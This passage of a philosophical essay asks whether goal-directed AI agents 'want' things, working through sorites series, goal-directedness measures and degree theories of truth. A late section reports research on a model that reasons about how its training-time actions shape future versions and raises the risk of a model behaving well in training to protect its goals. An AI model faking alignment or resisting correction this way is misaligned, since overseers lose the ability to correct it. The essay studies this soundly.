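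Separating them wouldn't end every dispute, though. A pleasure theorist and an action theorist can agree to discuss desires and not preferences, and about everything a rat without dopamine does, but still disagree about whether it wants sugar. Each will argue that the other has misunderstood what desire is. If "desire" refers to a natural kind, one of them may be right. If it doesn't, they may be arguing about which concept we should use, and their reasons will concern what the concept is for, such as predicting behaviour or deciding whose interests to consider. A range of resting values from 0.2 to 0.4 can't represent either disagreement, because neither is about how much planning is enough.

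## An agent whose goal-directedness is measured

A measurement would help with disputes about how much of something is enough for wanting, but it won't settle disputes about what wanting is. Computer scientists have proposed several measures of goal-directedness, which is how far a system's behaviour is organised around bringing about an outcome. In a simple simulated world, they can calculate it without deciding whether the system wants anything.

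A simulated agent moves on a grid where one square is its goal. On each move it acts at random with probability r, and otherwise makes the best available move towards the goal. We lower r from 1 to 0 in 100 equal steps and number the resulting agents from 0, which always moves at random, to 100, which always makes the best move. Agent 40 makes the best move 40 per cent of the time and moves at random otherwise.

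A sorites argument about these agents has to assume that agent 0 clearly doesn't want to reach the goal and that agent 100 clearly does. Many people would dispute the second assumption, since agent 100 could be a few lines of code. We can grant it for now, because the calculations require only a series with a clear case at each end.

### How well a goal predicts an agent

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) starts from Dennett's view that we may attribute a goal to a system when doing so helps us predict it. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better we can predict the system's actions by assuming it has the goal than by guessing at random.

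In their simplest example, a mouse has cheese on its left or its right and makes one move. To predict the move, we need to know how competent the mouse is as well as what its goal is. MacDermott and colleagues therefore use a family of models. For a single choice, each has this form:

probability of an action ∝ exp(β × expected utility of the action)

Utility is a number for how well an outcome serves the goal, and β is how reliably the agent picks the better action. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as β grows the model picks the best one almost every time. Among all the ways of reaching a given level of success, these models are the most random, so they assume as little else as possible about the agent. (Entropy is a measure of randomness, hence the name.) We then find the β that predicts the agent best and calculate:

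MEG = average of [log(model's probability for the action taken) − log(1 / number of options)]

The logarithms are natural, and if there are several decisions we add their scores. Suppose the mouse goes the right way 80 per cent of the time. The best model gives that move a probability of 0.8, and its average log probability is −0.50. A coin toss would get −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69.

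A score of 0 means that the goal predicts the agent's behavior no better than chance, but the agent may still have the goal. An agent scores 0 for any outcome it can't affect, so a prisoner who hopes for rain scores 0 for rain. MacDermott and colleagues accept that a lack of evidence for goal-directedness doesn't show that an agent lacks it.

The maximum score depends on the size of the task. It is 0.69 for one choice between two options but about 13.9 for ten choices among four, because a longer task gives an agent more opportunity to show that its success was not due to chance. An agent reaches the maximum if it always acts in the uniquely best way or always acts in the uniquely worst way, so a mouse that reliably runs from cheese scores as high as one that reliably finds it. The researchers note that adding a minus sign to the scores of agents that do worse than chance would distinguish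 the two.

### Uneven scores from even steps

We can calculate our agents' scores if we give each one a single choice between two directions. The last column previews a measure from 2025.

| Agent | Goes the right way | MEG | Share of the maximum | 2025 measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 50 | 75% | 0.13 | 19% | 0.50 |
| 60 | 80% | 0.19 | 28% | 0.60 |
| 90 | 95% | 0.49 | 71% | 0.90 |
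| 99 | 99.5% | 0.66 | 95% | 0.99 |
| 100 | 100% | 0.69 | 100% | 1 |

Equal steps in r produce unequal steps in MEG. Going from agent 0 to agent 1 adds about 0.00005, while going from agent 99 to agent 100 adds about 0.03, roughly 600 times as much. A rare mistake is strong evidence that an agent isn't perfect, whereas a few more good moves in a mostly random walk are hardly evidence of anything.

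MacDermott and colleagues found a similar pattern in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without stepping onto the cliff between them. With probability 0.3, wind pushes it one extra square up. When the agent made 10 per cent of its moves at random, its goal-directedness score for the designers' goal was 2.4. The score fell to 1.5 at 20 per cent, 0.20 at 50 per cent and 0.003 at 70 per cent, but rose from 0.001 to 0.008 between 80 and 90 per cent.

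In a second experiment, an agent that always made the best move scored 37.8. If the two experiments are comparable, making one move in ten at random lowered the score by more than nine tenths. Part of the reason may be that, in the models, a fallible agent makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones, whereas random moves are as likely beside a cliff as anywhere else. When the researchers searched for the goal that best predicted the same behaviour, the agent with 10 per cent random moves scored 26.1.

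They also made the task easier by widening the goal from one square to two, three and then four. The best agent's score for the designers' goal fell from 37.8 to 21.4 and 16.8, then rose slightly to 18.9. Reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence of goal-directedness, because an agent may do it by accident. But a dog doesn't want food any less when food is easy to find.

A tiny change in an agent can also change its score greatly. Two agents with nearly identical programs may differ in their first move, which takes one into a corridor where it behaves purposefully and the other into a corridor where it wanders. Small changes in how we build an agent therefore don't always produce small changes in its measured goal-directedness, though they do along our series for r.

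### What has changed since 2024

The 2024 measure runs together how hard an agent tries and how able it is, as Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, point out. An agent with poor eyesight might do everything it can to reach the goal and still score badly. They propose comparing an agent's performance with the best it could do given its own capabilities:

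goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) / (best performance within its capabilities − random performance)

An agent scores 1 if it makes full use of its capabilities, 0 if it performs at chance, and below 0 if it does worse. A score above 1 means that someone has underestimated its capabilities. The researchers developed the measure for language models, whose capabilities they estimated from separate subtasks.

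If there is one choice between two directions, and we assume that every agent could always choose correctly, the formula gives each of our agents a value of exactly 1 − r, shown in the last column of the table. Agent 50 is therefore halfway up one scale and less than a fifth of the way up the other, although its behavior is the same.

The result changes if we treat the randomness as a handicap. Suppose a faulty motor causes the random moves. Then agent 50 can't do any better than it does, so it scores 1. So does every other agent except agent 0, for which the formula divides zero by zero. The score now jumps at the first step instead of rising evenly from 0 to 1. The scores change, even though the agents move as before, because we now count the motor as part of the agent's capabilities rather than its use of them.

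In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. They imagine a mouse searching a grid that contains no cheese, where random wandering looks the same as pursuing cheese. They also imagine a grid where every route leads into a black hole, and suggest that whether the mouse counts as pursuing the black hole depends on how we set up the model. The second case seems to be a weaker objection than they think, because if every route has the same utility, the only model that MEG allows is the random one, and the mouse scores 0 however we draw the diagram. The first case shows again that a score of 0 can't mean "wants nothing", because the mouse may be searching hard.

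Their worry about granularity is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may be after this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if an agent can affect next week only by affecting tomorrow, its goal-directedness score is at least as high for tomorrow as for next week. A high score therefore doesn't distinguish an end from a means to it. But as with the amount of coffee that would satisfy Smith, we can be unsure what an agent is after without being unsure whether it is after anything.

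Other critics say that goals are too easy to attribute. According to *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), we can explain any system with inputs and outputs as pursuing some goal, even a rock, whose goal could be to convince all observers that it is a rock. Whether we count it as an agent then depends on which goals we were willing to consider. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) makes a similar point about a goal that every outcome satisfies equally. Attributing such a goal never leads to a false prediction, but never to a substantial one either. MEG gives that goal a score of 0, but it handles the rock less well. MacDermott and colleagues admit that any agent without randomness gets the maximum score for a goal that consists of its own actions, so they leave those actions out of the outcomes that a goal can concern.

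*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) raises a third complaint, that inferring agency from behaviour alone is circular and can mislead us about what is happening inside a system. MEG isn't circular as a measure of behaviour, but the objection applies if we treat a high score as proof of something more.

One remedy is to look inside the agent as well as at its behaviour. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) compare an agent's moves with the best ones and decode where it represents itself and the goal as being. Rajcic and Søgaard had doubted that this sort of internal search would work. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and a classifier couldn't tell from the networks' weights which task each had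 learned. That result is a reason for caution about reading raw weights, but Arghal and colleagues read a network's activity while it works, and they recovered a rough map from it.

Another remedy is to change the agent's surroundings. *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents a theorem by Richens and Everitt about agents that perform close to optimally under every change of a certain kind. In almost all cases that meet the theorem's conditions, such an agent's choices are enough to reconstruct an approximate causal model of whatever affects its goal. If the agent performs optimally, they are enough to reconstruct that causal structure exactly. Testing an agent in altered surroundings can therefore reveal something about what it registers as well as how it behaves, but neither this nor the other refinements set a score at which wanting begins.

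### Truth by degrees

Degree theorists hold that no such score is needed. On their view, "agent 50 doesn't want to reach the goal" can have any degree of truth from 0 (wholly false) to 1 (wholly true). In 1969, the computer scientist Joseph Goguen proposed replacing the two ordinary truth values with infinitely many. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one motivation is that if John is balder than Jo, "John is bald" seems truer than "Jo is bald".

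Unlike Dennett's "sorta", degrees come with rules for reasoning, usually those of the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz. If P has degree p and Q has degree q, then:

- "Not P" has degree 1 − p.
- "P and Q" has the lower of the two degrees.
- "P or Q" has the higher of the two.
- "If P then Q" has degree 1 if q is at least as high as p, and otherwise 1 − (p − q).

By the last rule, a conditional falls short of full truth by as much as the degree of truth drops from its first part to its second. Suppose the degree of truth of "it doesn't want to reach the goal" falls evenly from 1 for agent 0 to 0 for agent 100. It is 0.50 for agent 50 and 0.49 for agent 51, so the conditional "if agent 50 doesn't want to reach the goal, neither does agent 51" has degree 1 − 0.01, or 0.99, as do the other 99 conditionals. The first premise is wholly true and every conditional is almost wholly true, yet the conclusion,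 that agent 100 doesn't want to reach the goal, has degree 0.

The argument's flaw depends on how we define validity. If a valid argument only has to lead from wholly true premises to a wholly true conclusion, this one is valid, but its conditionals aren't wholly true. The philosopher Kenton Machina proposed in 1976 that the conclusion of a valid argument must be at least as true as its least true premise. By that standard even one step is invalid, because "Agent 50 doesn't want to reach the goal" is true to degree 0.50 and the next conditional to degree 0.99, but the conclusion about agent 51 is true only to degree 0.49.

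Nicholas Smith (2008), in *Vagueness and Degrees of Truth*, keeps ordinary logic by using a different standard of validity, on which an argument is valid if its conclusion never falls below 0.5 when all its premises are above 0.5. Smith also reads "if P then Q" as "not P, or Q". Such a conditional is almost completely true near the ends of the series but only half true in the middle. In the conditional from agent 50 to agent 51, for instance, "not P" has degree 0.50 and "Q" has degree 0.49, so the conditional takes the higher degree, 0.50. The sorites argument is valid, but this premise isn't true enough to use because its degree isn't above 0.5.

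Smith has a good explanation of why the tolerance premise is tempting. When two things are very similar in the respects relevant to a vague word, the claims that the word applies to each are very similar in truth. One step on the dial therefore makes almost no difference to how true it is that the agent wants something, and we easily mistake almost no difference for none. Replacing the tolerance premise with this principle avoids the paradox, because a hundred very small differences can add up to a large one.

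### How small shortfalls add up

The British philosopher Dorothy Edgington developed this last idea with degrees that behave like probabilities. In a lottery with 100 tickets and one winner, the statement that a particular ticket will lose has a probability of 0.99, but the statement that all the tickets will lose has a probability of 0. We can reasonably be confident of each statement about a single ticket and still reject the conclusion that follows from all of them.

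Edgington calls her degrees verities. In a valid argument, the conclusion's shortfall from full verity can't be greater than the sum of the premises' shortfalls. An argument with two premises at 0.99 therefore has a conclusion of at least 0.98, which is why we can usually rely on short arguments about vague matters. Our argument has 100 conditionals, each short by 0.01, so its conclusion can have a verity of 0. Edgington notices the same structure in the dieter who doesn't care about the difference one chocolate makes.

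The two theories agree about each conditional, if we read Edgington's as "not both P and not Q". They disagree about some other statements:

| Statement | Łukasiewicz rules | Edgington |
|---|---|---|
| Any one conditional | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| The tolerance premise, that all 100 hold | 0.99 | 0 |
| Wanting starts at some step | 0.5 | 1 |
| Agent 50 wants to reach the goal and doesn't | 0.5 | 0 |

Under the Łukasiewicz rules, a general statement is as true as its least true instance, so the tolerance premise is true to degree 0.99. This makes the short, inductive form of the argument awkward, because it has only two premises, one wholly true and the other nearly so, but a wholly false conclusion. On Edgington's account, only one conditional can fail, and each is false to degree 0.01. These degrees add up to 1, so it is wholly false that all the conditionals hold.

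For the same reason, "wanting starts at some step" has a verity of 1, while "wanting starts at this step" has a verity of at most 0.01 for any given step. Supervaluationists say something similar, but they can't give each step a small share of the verity. Under the Łukasiewicz rules, it is only half true that wanting starts at some step. The two main versions of degree theory therefore disagree about how true it is that there is no line.

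It is also unclear what verities are. Edgington holds that every statement is true or false, and denies that verities are additional truth values. *Verities and truth-values* examines her suggestion that describing statements by their verities doesn't compete with describing them as true or false. It rejects the suggestion because ordinary true-or-false semantics conflicts with plausible principles about how verities and truth values are related. If every statement about our agents has a verity and is also either true or false, then "it wants to reach the goal" changes from false to true at some step in the series. We can use verities to reason about the middle of the series, but that step is still the epistemicist's hidden line.

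### Three numbers for one agent

So far we have assumed that the truth of "it wants to reach the goal" rises evenly with the agent's measured goal-directedness. Nothing we have measured supports that assumption. At least three quantities are involved: how strongly an agent wants an outcome, how goal-directed it is towards that outcome, and how true it is that it wants the outcome.

It can be perfectly true that you want a biscuit even if you want it only faintly. A starving dog with damaged balance may want food desperately while its movements look nearly random, and a dog with nothing else to do may walk straight to a biscuit it hardly cares about. MEG does not measure how strongly an agent wants something. If we double the utility of the cheese, the best-fitting β halves and the model makes the same predictions, so the mouse that goes the right way 80 per cent of the time still scores 0.19.

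High goal-directedness also doesn't make it true that a system wants anything. A thermostat that always switches its heater the right way could get the highest score its two options allow and score higher than a dog that stops to sniff a lamp post on the way to its bowl. If a higher score made "it wants something" truer, the claim would be truer of the thermostat than of the dog. Behaving less randomly is at most one of the ways something can come closer to wanting.

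Even a good measurement can leave the degree of truth unsettled, as with the word "tall". We can measure a man's height to the millimetre, and only height matters to whether he is tall compared with other men. But "he is tall" is wholly false at both 140 and 145 cm, so the extra 5 cm doesn't make it any truer. Going from 175 to 180 cm does make it truer, and above some height it is wholly true. To get from heights to degrees of truth, we need a curve that is flat, then rises, then is flat again, and measuring height doesn't determine where that curve bends.

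In *Vagueness by numbers*, Keefe (1998) argues that once we have given someone a number for height, we have no use for a separate number for degree of tallness. Smith (2003) replied that she was wrong to see a confusion here. The flat stretches of the curve relating height to degree of tallness support him, since a man of 205 cm is taller than a man of 200 cm, but it is no truer that he is tall. They also show how much a degree theorist has to add to the height measurements.

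Wanting is a harder case because there are several scales and no agreement that any of them is the right one. Suppose the degree to which "it wants to reach the goal" is true equals the agent's share of the maximum MEG for a single choice. The first conditional would then be true to degree 0.9999 and the last to about 0.95. The shortfalls would still add up to 1, so degree theory could still answer the argument. But with the faulty motor, the 2025 measure jumps to 1 at the first step. If the degree of truth equalled that score instead, the first conditional would be wholly false and there would be a sharp line.

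### It wants to and it doesn't

Under the Łukasiewicz rules, "agent 50 wants to reach the goal and doesn't want to reach the goal" is true to degree 0.5, since both of its parts are. Many philosophers find this unacceptable, because a contradiction seems wholly false whatever the agent is like.

We sometimes say "it does and it doesn't" about a borderline case, and a degree theorist can take that as support. A comparison of two agents is harder for the theorist to explain. On the degree theory, "Agent 50 wants to reach the goal and agent 51 doesn't" is true to degree 0.49, yet agent 51 differs only by making slightly fewer random moves. Nobody would say "it does and it doesn't" about that comparison. The difficulty arises because the theory calculates the degree of truth of "P and Q" from the degrees of P and Q alone, without considering how the two statements are connected.

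Łukasiewicz's logic also allows a stricter "and", whose degree is p + q − 1, or 0 if that is negative. The contradiction about agent 50 then gets 0, as it should. But "agent 50 wants to reach the goal and agent 50 wants to reach the goal" also gets 0, though it only repeats a half-true statement.

Smith can limit the problem, because under the Łukasiewicz rules no contradiction is ever more than half true. A premise has to be above 0.5 to support a conclusion, so we could never use a contradiction to prove anything, though contradictions would still sound just as odd. Edgington avoids the problem entirely, because the chance of getting both heads and tails is zero even though each has a probability of 0.5. To do this, she gives up the simple rule for "and", which was one of the attractions of degrees.

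### Why 0.37 and not 0.38?

Replacing a yes or no with an exact decimal can seem to make the problem worse. If it is hard to believe that our use of "wants" determines which agent is the first to want something, it is no easier to believe that this use makes "agent 37 wants to reach the goal" true to degree exactly 0.37.

A degree theorist could say there is a correct number but nobody can know it. That would bring back hidden facts about usage, many more than epistemicists need.

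The explanation depends on the change being gradual, so it needs more than the order of the agents. A more modest reply, that agent 38 comes closer than agent 37 to wanting but the decimals mean nothing, therefore gives up too much. Suppose the truth of "it doesn't want to reach the goal" falls slowly from 1 to 0.99 over agents 0 to 49, drops to 0.01 at agent 50, and falls slowly to 0 after that. The order is the same as before, but the line is now almost sharp, and the conditional from agent 49 to agent 50 has degree 0.02.

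Degree theorists can also treat the numbers as a model, much as an engineer might treat a steel beam as perfectly uniform. They mean the shape of the curve to be informative, but not the third decimal place. In 2012 Keefe asked whether they are entitled to use the numbers while ignoring their precision. Treating the numbers as a model seems reasonable for the claim that each step makes a small difference, which would still hold under many changes to the numbers. It works less well for the claim that a contradiction is exactly half true.

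Smith answers that many assignments of degrees are equally acceptable and none is uniquely correct. Agent 37 might get 0.37 on one assignment and 0.31 on another. If every acceptable assignment changes gradually, we can still say that no step makes a large difference. This answer combines degrees with something like the supervaluationist's set of precisifications. Like supervaluationism, it has trouble with higher-order vagueness, because it is unclear which assignments are acceptable.

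A measure of goal-directedness may not even rank agents by how close they are to wanting. The encyclopedia gives the example of two reddish patches that differ in hue, brightness and saturation, so that we can't say which is redder. Similarly, one agent might head for its goal without a mistake but give up at the first closed door, while another wanders a good deal but tries every other way in. Neither is obviously closer to wanting to reach the goal, nor are they obviously equally close.

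### Levin's continuum

*Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) describes the American biologist Michael Levin's view that goal-directed competence runs in a continuum from cells and tissues through whole organisms and groups to engineered systems. Tissues can solve problems by regenerating or by growing into a particular form, without language, deliberation or a brain. Systems on the continuum differ in their scale, their memory, how far ahead their goals lie and how well they adapt, so it is more like a space than a single line from thermostat to dog.

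Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, who work at an AI company, are sympathetic to Levin, but they warn that without practical ways of measuring, the continuum risks remaining an "inspiring yet ambiguous metaphor". If we say only that a regenerating flatworm and a dog lie on the same continuum, we haven't said how far apart they are, in which respects, or what observation would show that we had misplaced them. Accepting a continuum also doesn't commit us to one theory of vagueness. Height is continuous, but an epistemicist still believes there is an exact height at which a man becomes tall.

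They propose to supplement benchmark scores with profiles of many separately tested traits. For artificial agents, these include how well confidence matches accuracy and how easily a user can talk the system out of a correct answer. This would make part of Levin's space measurable, but neither trait is a measure of wanting, because a system could be well calibrated and hard to mislead without having anything at stake in its answers.

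## A language-model agent under the three replies

Suppose a developer gives an AI agent a program that fails three of its tests, and asks it to make them all pass. The agent reads the files, edits one, runs the tests, finds that one still fails, and tries a different change. It keeps notes, so the next morning it carries on from where it stopped. People who watch this "repair agent" readily say that it wants to finish the task. They have more reason to say so than with the simulated agents on the grid, because the repair agent gets around obstacles that nobody listed in advance.

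### From text predictor to agent

The repair agent is built around a language model, a network with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Given some text, the model calculates a probability for each word that could come next. It learns to do this by training on a huge amount of human writing. At this stage, if you type a request to fix a program, the model may well continue with another request, since one bug report often follows another on a web page.

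Developers then train the model on requests paired with good responses, and it starts to answer requests. Reinforcement learning usually comes next. The model attempts tasks that a computer can check, such as making software tests pass, and each update makes the choices that led to success more likely. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, describes algorithms that let the model learn continuously from long and varied interactions.

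The remaining additions do not change the model's weights. An ordinary program scans the model's output, runs any command it finds there, and adds the result to the model's next input. This repeats until the model outputs a message that it has finished or the loop reaches a limit. Another short program saves the model's notes and adds them to its input at the next session.

The loop lets the model change files instead of only producing text, but it is a poor place to draw a sharp line between feedback control and wanting. We could make that step smaller by allowing one command per task, then two, and so on up to a thousand. We could also attach the loop to a model that writes random words, and nobody would say that the result wants anything.

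Ferreira (2026) argues more generally, in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, that a system can have a model, memory, tools, planning and a feedback loop and still not be an agent, because agency depends on how the parts work together. Ferreira holds that an agent must have all of five elements: perception, intent, a sense of what matters in the situation, constraint and feedback. Above this minimum, agency comes in degrees. But each element has to be present only "at least in part", which leaves open how little intent is enough and so raises the same difficulty as the first setting above zero on the heating controller's dials.

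### One update at a time

Training supplies a sorites series that nobody had to invent. Each update changes the weights slightly:

new weights = old weights + learning rate × adjustment

Each update changes the model in the direction that would have made the successful choices more likely, scaled by a very small learning rate. Neighbouring versions of the model differ by one such update. Developers can save copies during training, and in principle they could save every version.

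The versions the public hears about are much further apart. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai produced GLM-5.3 by scaling up the fine-tuning recipe for GLM-5.2 and applying it to a larger and more varied set of simulated workplaces. Part of the recipe trains on the model's attempts one at a time instead of waiting for a whole batch, so a single step in the series can be as small as what the model learns from one attempt at one task.

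The heating controller had a first setting above zero on each dial, and a philosopher could draw the line there. In the training series, the tendency to do any particular thing has no such starting point, because the usual formula for turning a model's calculations into probabilities never gives exactly zero. Even a network with random weights has some minute chance of writing the command that runs the tests, and training only raises that chance. A philosopher could still look inside the network for the first setting at which some mechanism for representing goals begins to have an influence, but that would be much harder to find than the zero on a dial.

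The series is also less orderly than the controller's. An update that improves the model at one task can make it slightly worse at another, so version 40,001 may give up a little sooner than version 40,000. If there is an exact line, training might cross it several times. The puzzle remains, because the line-drawing form of the argument requires only that the first version wants nothing and the last wants something.

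### When behaviour jumps

Suppose someone compares two saved versions of the agent and finds that the earlier one always stops after a failed edit, while the later one always retries. They might be tempted to conclude that wanting began between the two versions.

A simple model shows why that would be a mistake. Let x measure how strongly the model favours trying again over giving up. The probability that it tries again is

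p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Suppose x starts at −5 and each of 1,000 updates raises it by 0.01. The probability of trying again then rises from 0.7 per cent to 99.3 per cent, and no update adds more than about a quarter of a percentage point. If the model picks each option with its assigned probability, its behaviour changes smoothly. If developers instead set it always to pick the likelier option, version 499 always gives up and version 501 always tries again. The weights are the same under either setting, so the jump depends on a choice developers make after training.

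Long tasks can also turn a small gain in reliability per move into a jump in the share of tasks finished. If a task needs 50 correct moves in a row and the model gets each one right 95 per cent of the time, it finishes about 8 per cent of its tasks. At 99 per cent per move, it finishes about 60 per cent.

Researchers might find that a jump occurred because, around a certain update, one internal representation of the goal began to guide many kinds of action. A follower of Sterelny would then have a reason to say that wanting started there. But that reason would depend on the mechanism and a theory of what wanting is, so it would be just as good if the mechanism had appeared slowly.

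Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common. Researchers could use this kind of method to find out how fast the habit of trying again spreads through the training series, and why, but not how much of that habit a system needs before it wants something.

### How hard language models try

In the spring of 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on tasks with simulated blocks. In one task, a model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model could measure them any number of times, but each measurement had a typical error of 10 per cent. One measurement of an 8 cm block is typically off by about 0.8 cm, while the average of 16 measurements is typically off by only 0.2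 cm, so a model is likely to do better if it measures repeatedly.

To find out what each model could do, the researchers first asked it only to estimate the height of a block. They then simulated the towers it would have built with estimates that accurate, and compared them with the towers it actually built. Suppose random choices give a tower of 15 cm, the model's estimates are good enough for 18 cm, and it builds one of 17 cm. Its goal-directedness is then (17 − 15) / (18 − 15), or about 0.67.

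Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was the first part of a larger job than when it was the whole job. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and went ahead without doing so. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but even they seemed to fall slightly short on two of the four main tasks, though the gap was too small to be sure. The models ranked in roughly the same order on each task, and the order was similar when a tower collapsed halfway through and the model could either rebuild it or give up.

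Today's agents are far more capable than any of these eight models, so we can infer little from the scores about a repair agent in late 2026. The stable order still suggests that effort is a fairly general trait of a model. But the researchers measured effort only towards the goal in the prompt. Developers may also have trained a model to keep its answers short, and it may stop measuring early for that reason. Stopping early would then not show that the model didn't want to reach the goal in the prompt.

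The researchers also changed the instructions. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter. People react in much the same way. But a good predictor of human writing would also follow a discouraging sentence with a half-hearted attempt, so we can't tell from this result whether the sentence weakened a desire or changed what the model was imitating.

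Arghal and colleagues asked a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, to find its way through grids up to 15 squares wide. Rotating or reflecting a grid did not significantly change the model's performance, which suggests that it was responding to the task rather than to an accident of the layout. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. The researchers then removed the door but left the key, which was now useless. The model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of its attempts, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards the key. In grids with two equally short routes, it collected a useless key 67 per cent of the time.

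The researchers suggest that the model learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games. If so, its detours resemble a rat's habit of pressing a lever for food it no longer wants. The moves alone don't rule out that the model wants keys, although a tendency that weak and that insensitive to circumstances is a poor example of wanting.

The rough map that the researchers decoded from the model's activity helps explain its mistakes. On average, about 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map, so many failures seem to have come from a mistaken picture of the grid rather than a lack of effort. This is some evidence for a state that functions as a belief, but altering the activity at a single layer didn't change what the model did, so we don't yet know how it uses the map. The evidence for a desire is weaker. The map shows where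 the goal square is, but a system could represent that without being inclined to go there.

### Reasoning about the next version

In October 2026, the AI safety organisation Apollo Research published *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026). The report found that the model occasionally reasons about how its present actions could shape future models, which no thermostat or wasp does. It might reason, for example, that if it misbehaves now, training could reinforce the misbehaviour and make it more likely later. The researchers call this update-aware reasoning. They weren't trying to elicit it, and it happened in tests that didn't mention training.

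A model with bad goals could behave well during training so that training wouldn't change those goals, which matters for safety. In Højmark and Newman's examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to believe its developers wanted the goals it was protecting.

This is relevant to wanting in a way that building block towers isn't. Jonas objected that nothing goes well or badly for a homing torpedo. A system that acts now so that its successors will keep certain goals looks more like something with a stake in the future. It also looks less like a system merely carrying out its latest instruction, since no instruction mentioned its successors.

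There is reason for caution, though, because the reasoning is occasional and the model learned from human text that includes much discussion of AI systems protecting their goals. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that it developed during reinforcement learning, out of elaborate reasoning about what would earn a reward. If so, the same words could come from an aim to score well or from an aim to preserve certain goals. OpenAI reports a similar difficulty with one of its training runs. By the end, the model reasoned about its tests so elaborately that researchers struggled to tell whether it thought it was in training.

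We also need to know whether the reasoning affects what the model does. *Training agents on the aftermath of their actions*, a post from August 2026, distinguishes being able to explain what an action would lead to from letting that knowledge constrain the action at the time. Gemini 1.5 Pro's remark about measuring again is a small example of knowledge that had little influence on action. For GLM-5.3, an experimenter could vary how likely training seems to the model and see whether its choices change as well as its explanations. If its choices did change, we would have good evidence that it was pursuing something beyond the immediate task.

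Even then, the Apollo report wouldn't establish a sharp line. An early version of the model might reason like this in one transcript in a million and a later version in one in a hundred, and no single training update between them would stand out. Højmark and Newman urge researchers to look for the tendency throughout training, not just in the finished model. That would show how it developed.

### Desires, quasi-desires and none at all

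Philosophers and AI researchers who accept all of this evidence still disagree about whether such agents want anything. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that advanced AI is likely to be disastrous, avoid the question by speaking of "wantlike" behaviour. *The Road to Wanting*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, traces this behaviour from thermostats through Fabre's wasps to beavers. A thermostat whose thermometer sticks at 67 °F runs the heater for ever, but a beaver whose twigs keep breaking can probably learn to look for different ones.

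One explanation for the gradual development of planning is that planning is useful. A driver who knows the map can find another route when a road closes, but one who has only memorised a list of turns can't. Even a little planning helps an organism survive and reproduce, so natural selection can build the ability gradually. The same argument applies to the repair agent, since training that rewards finished tasks will tend to favour general ways of getting round obstacles. This is a good reason to expect training to produce wantlike behaviour, but it leaves open whether sufficiently wantlike behaviour is wanting.

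*AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) discusses language agents, which combine a language model with components such as memory and planning. According to a summary in teaching slides from Sorbonne Université, the paper argues that the leading theories of mind together imply that language agents plausibly have beliefs and desires, and that leading theories of wellbeing then imply that things can go well or badly for them. On one such theory, things go well for an agent to the extent that it gets what it wants. This reverses Jonas's order, because the agent would have something at stake as a result of having desires.

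The argument depends on the claim that these agents meet the conditions in each theory, and a critic can examine how a particular agent works and deny that it meets them. The slides also point out that the class is varied. It includes characters in a simulated town, robots and a program that plays Minecraft, so a verdict on one of them may not apply to the repair agent. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* asks separately whether language models have internal representations and whether they are disposed to act. The map from the grid experiment bears mainly on representation, and the tower tests bear mainly on action.

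In the abstract for a May 2026 talk, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers (2026) more cautiously calls the systems we talk to "at least quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-desire if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something with the desire. By this definition, the repair agent has a quasi-desire to make the tests pass, whether or not it has a real desire to.

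"Quasi" differs from Dennett's "sorta", which means that a word partly fits. A person with an ordinary desire also has the matching quasi-desire, so calling something a quasi-desire doesn't imply that it falls short of a real one. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, could be said to have a quasi-desire to know more about the person typing. To Congdon, ELIZA and a language model seem to differ in quality, not degree, and he thinks we must eventually decide which beliefs are real. His example shows how little it takes to have a quasi-desire, but it's a weaker objection to using the term, because Chalmers introduces it to leave that decision open.

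Chalmers also argues that what we talk to is best understood as a virtual entity tied to the memory of a conversation, rather than as the model itself. If he is right, we have to be careful about what the members of the training series are, because training changes the model, but the thing that might want to finish the repair exists only while its notes and conversation continue. One model could support thousands of such agents at once, each with a different task.

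The philosopher Leonard Dung proposed in 2024 that we describe a system's agency along several dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, direct effect on the world, long-term planning and acting for reasons. The repair agent might rank high on planning and low on autonomy, since it starts work only when someone gives it a task. A profile is more informative than a yes or no, but two agents with different profiles may have no overall ranking, and a sorites series needs its members to be ranked.

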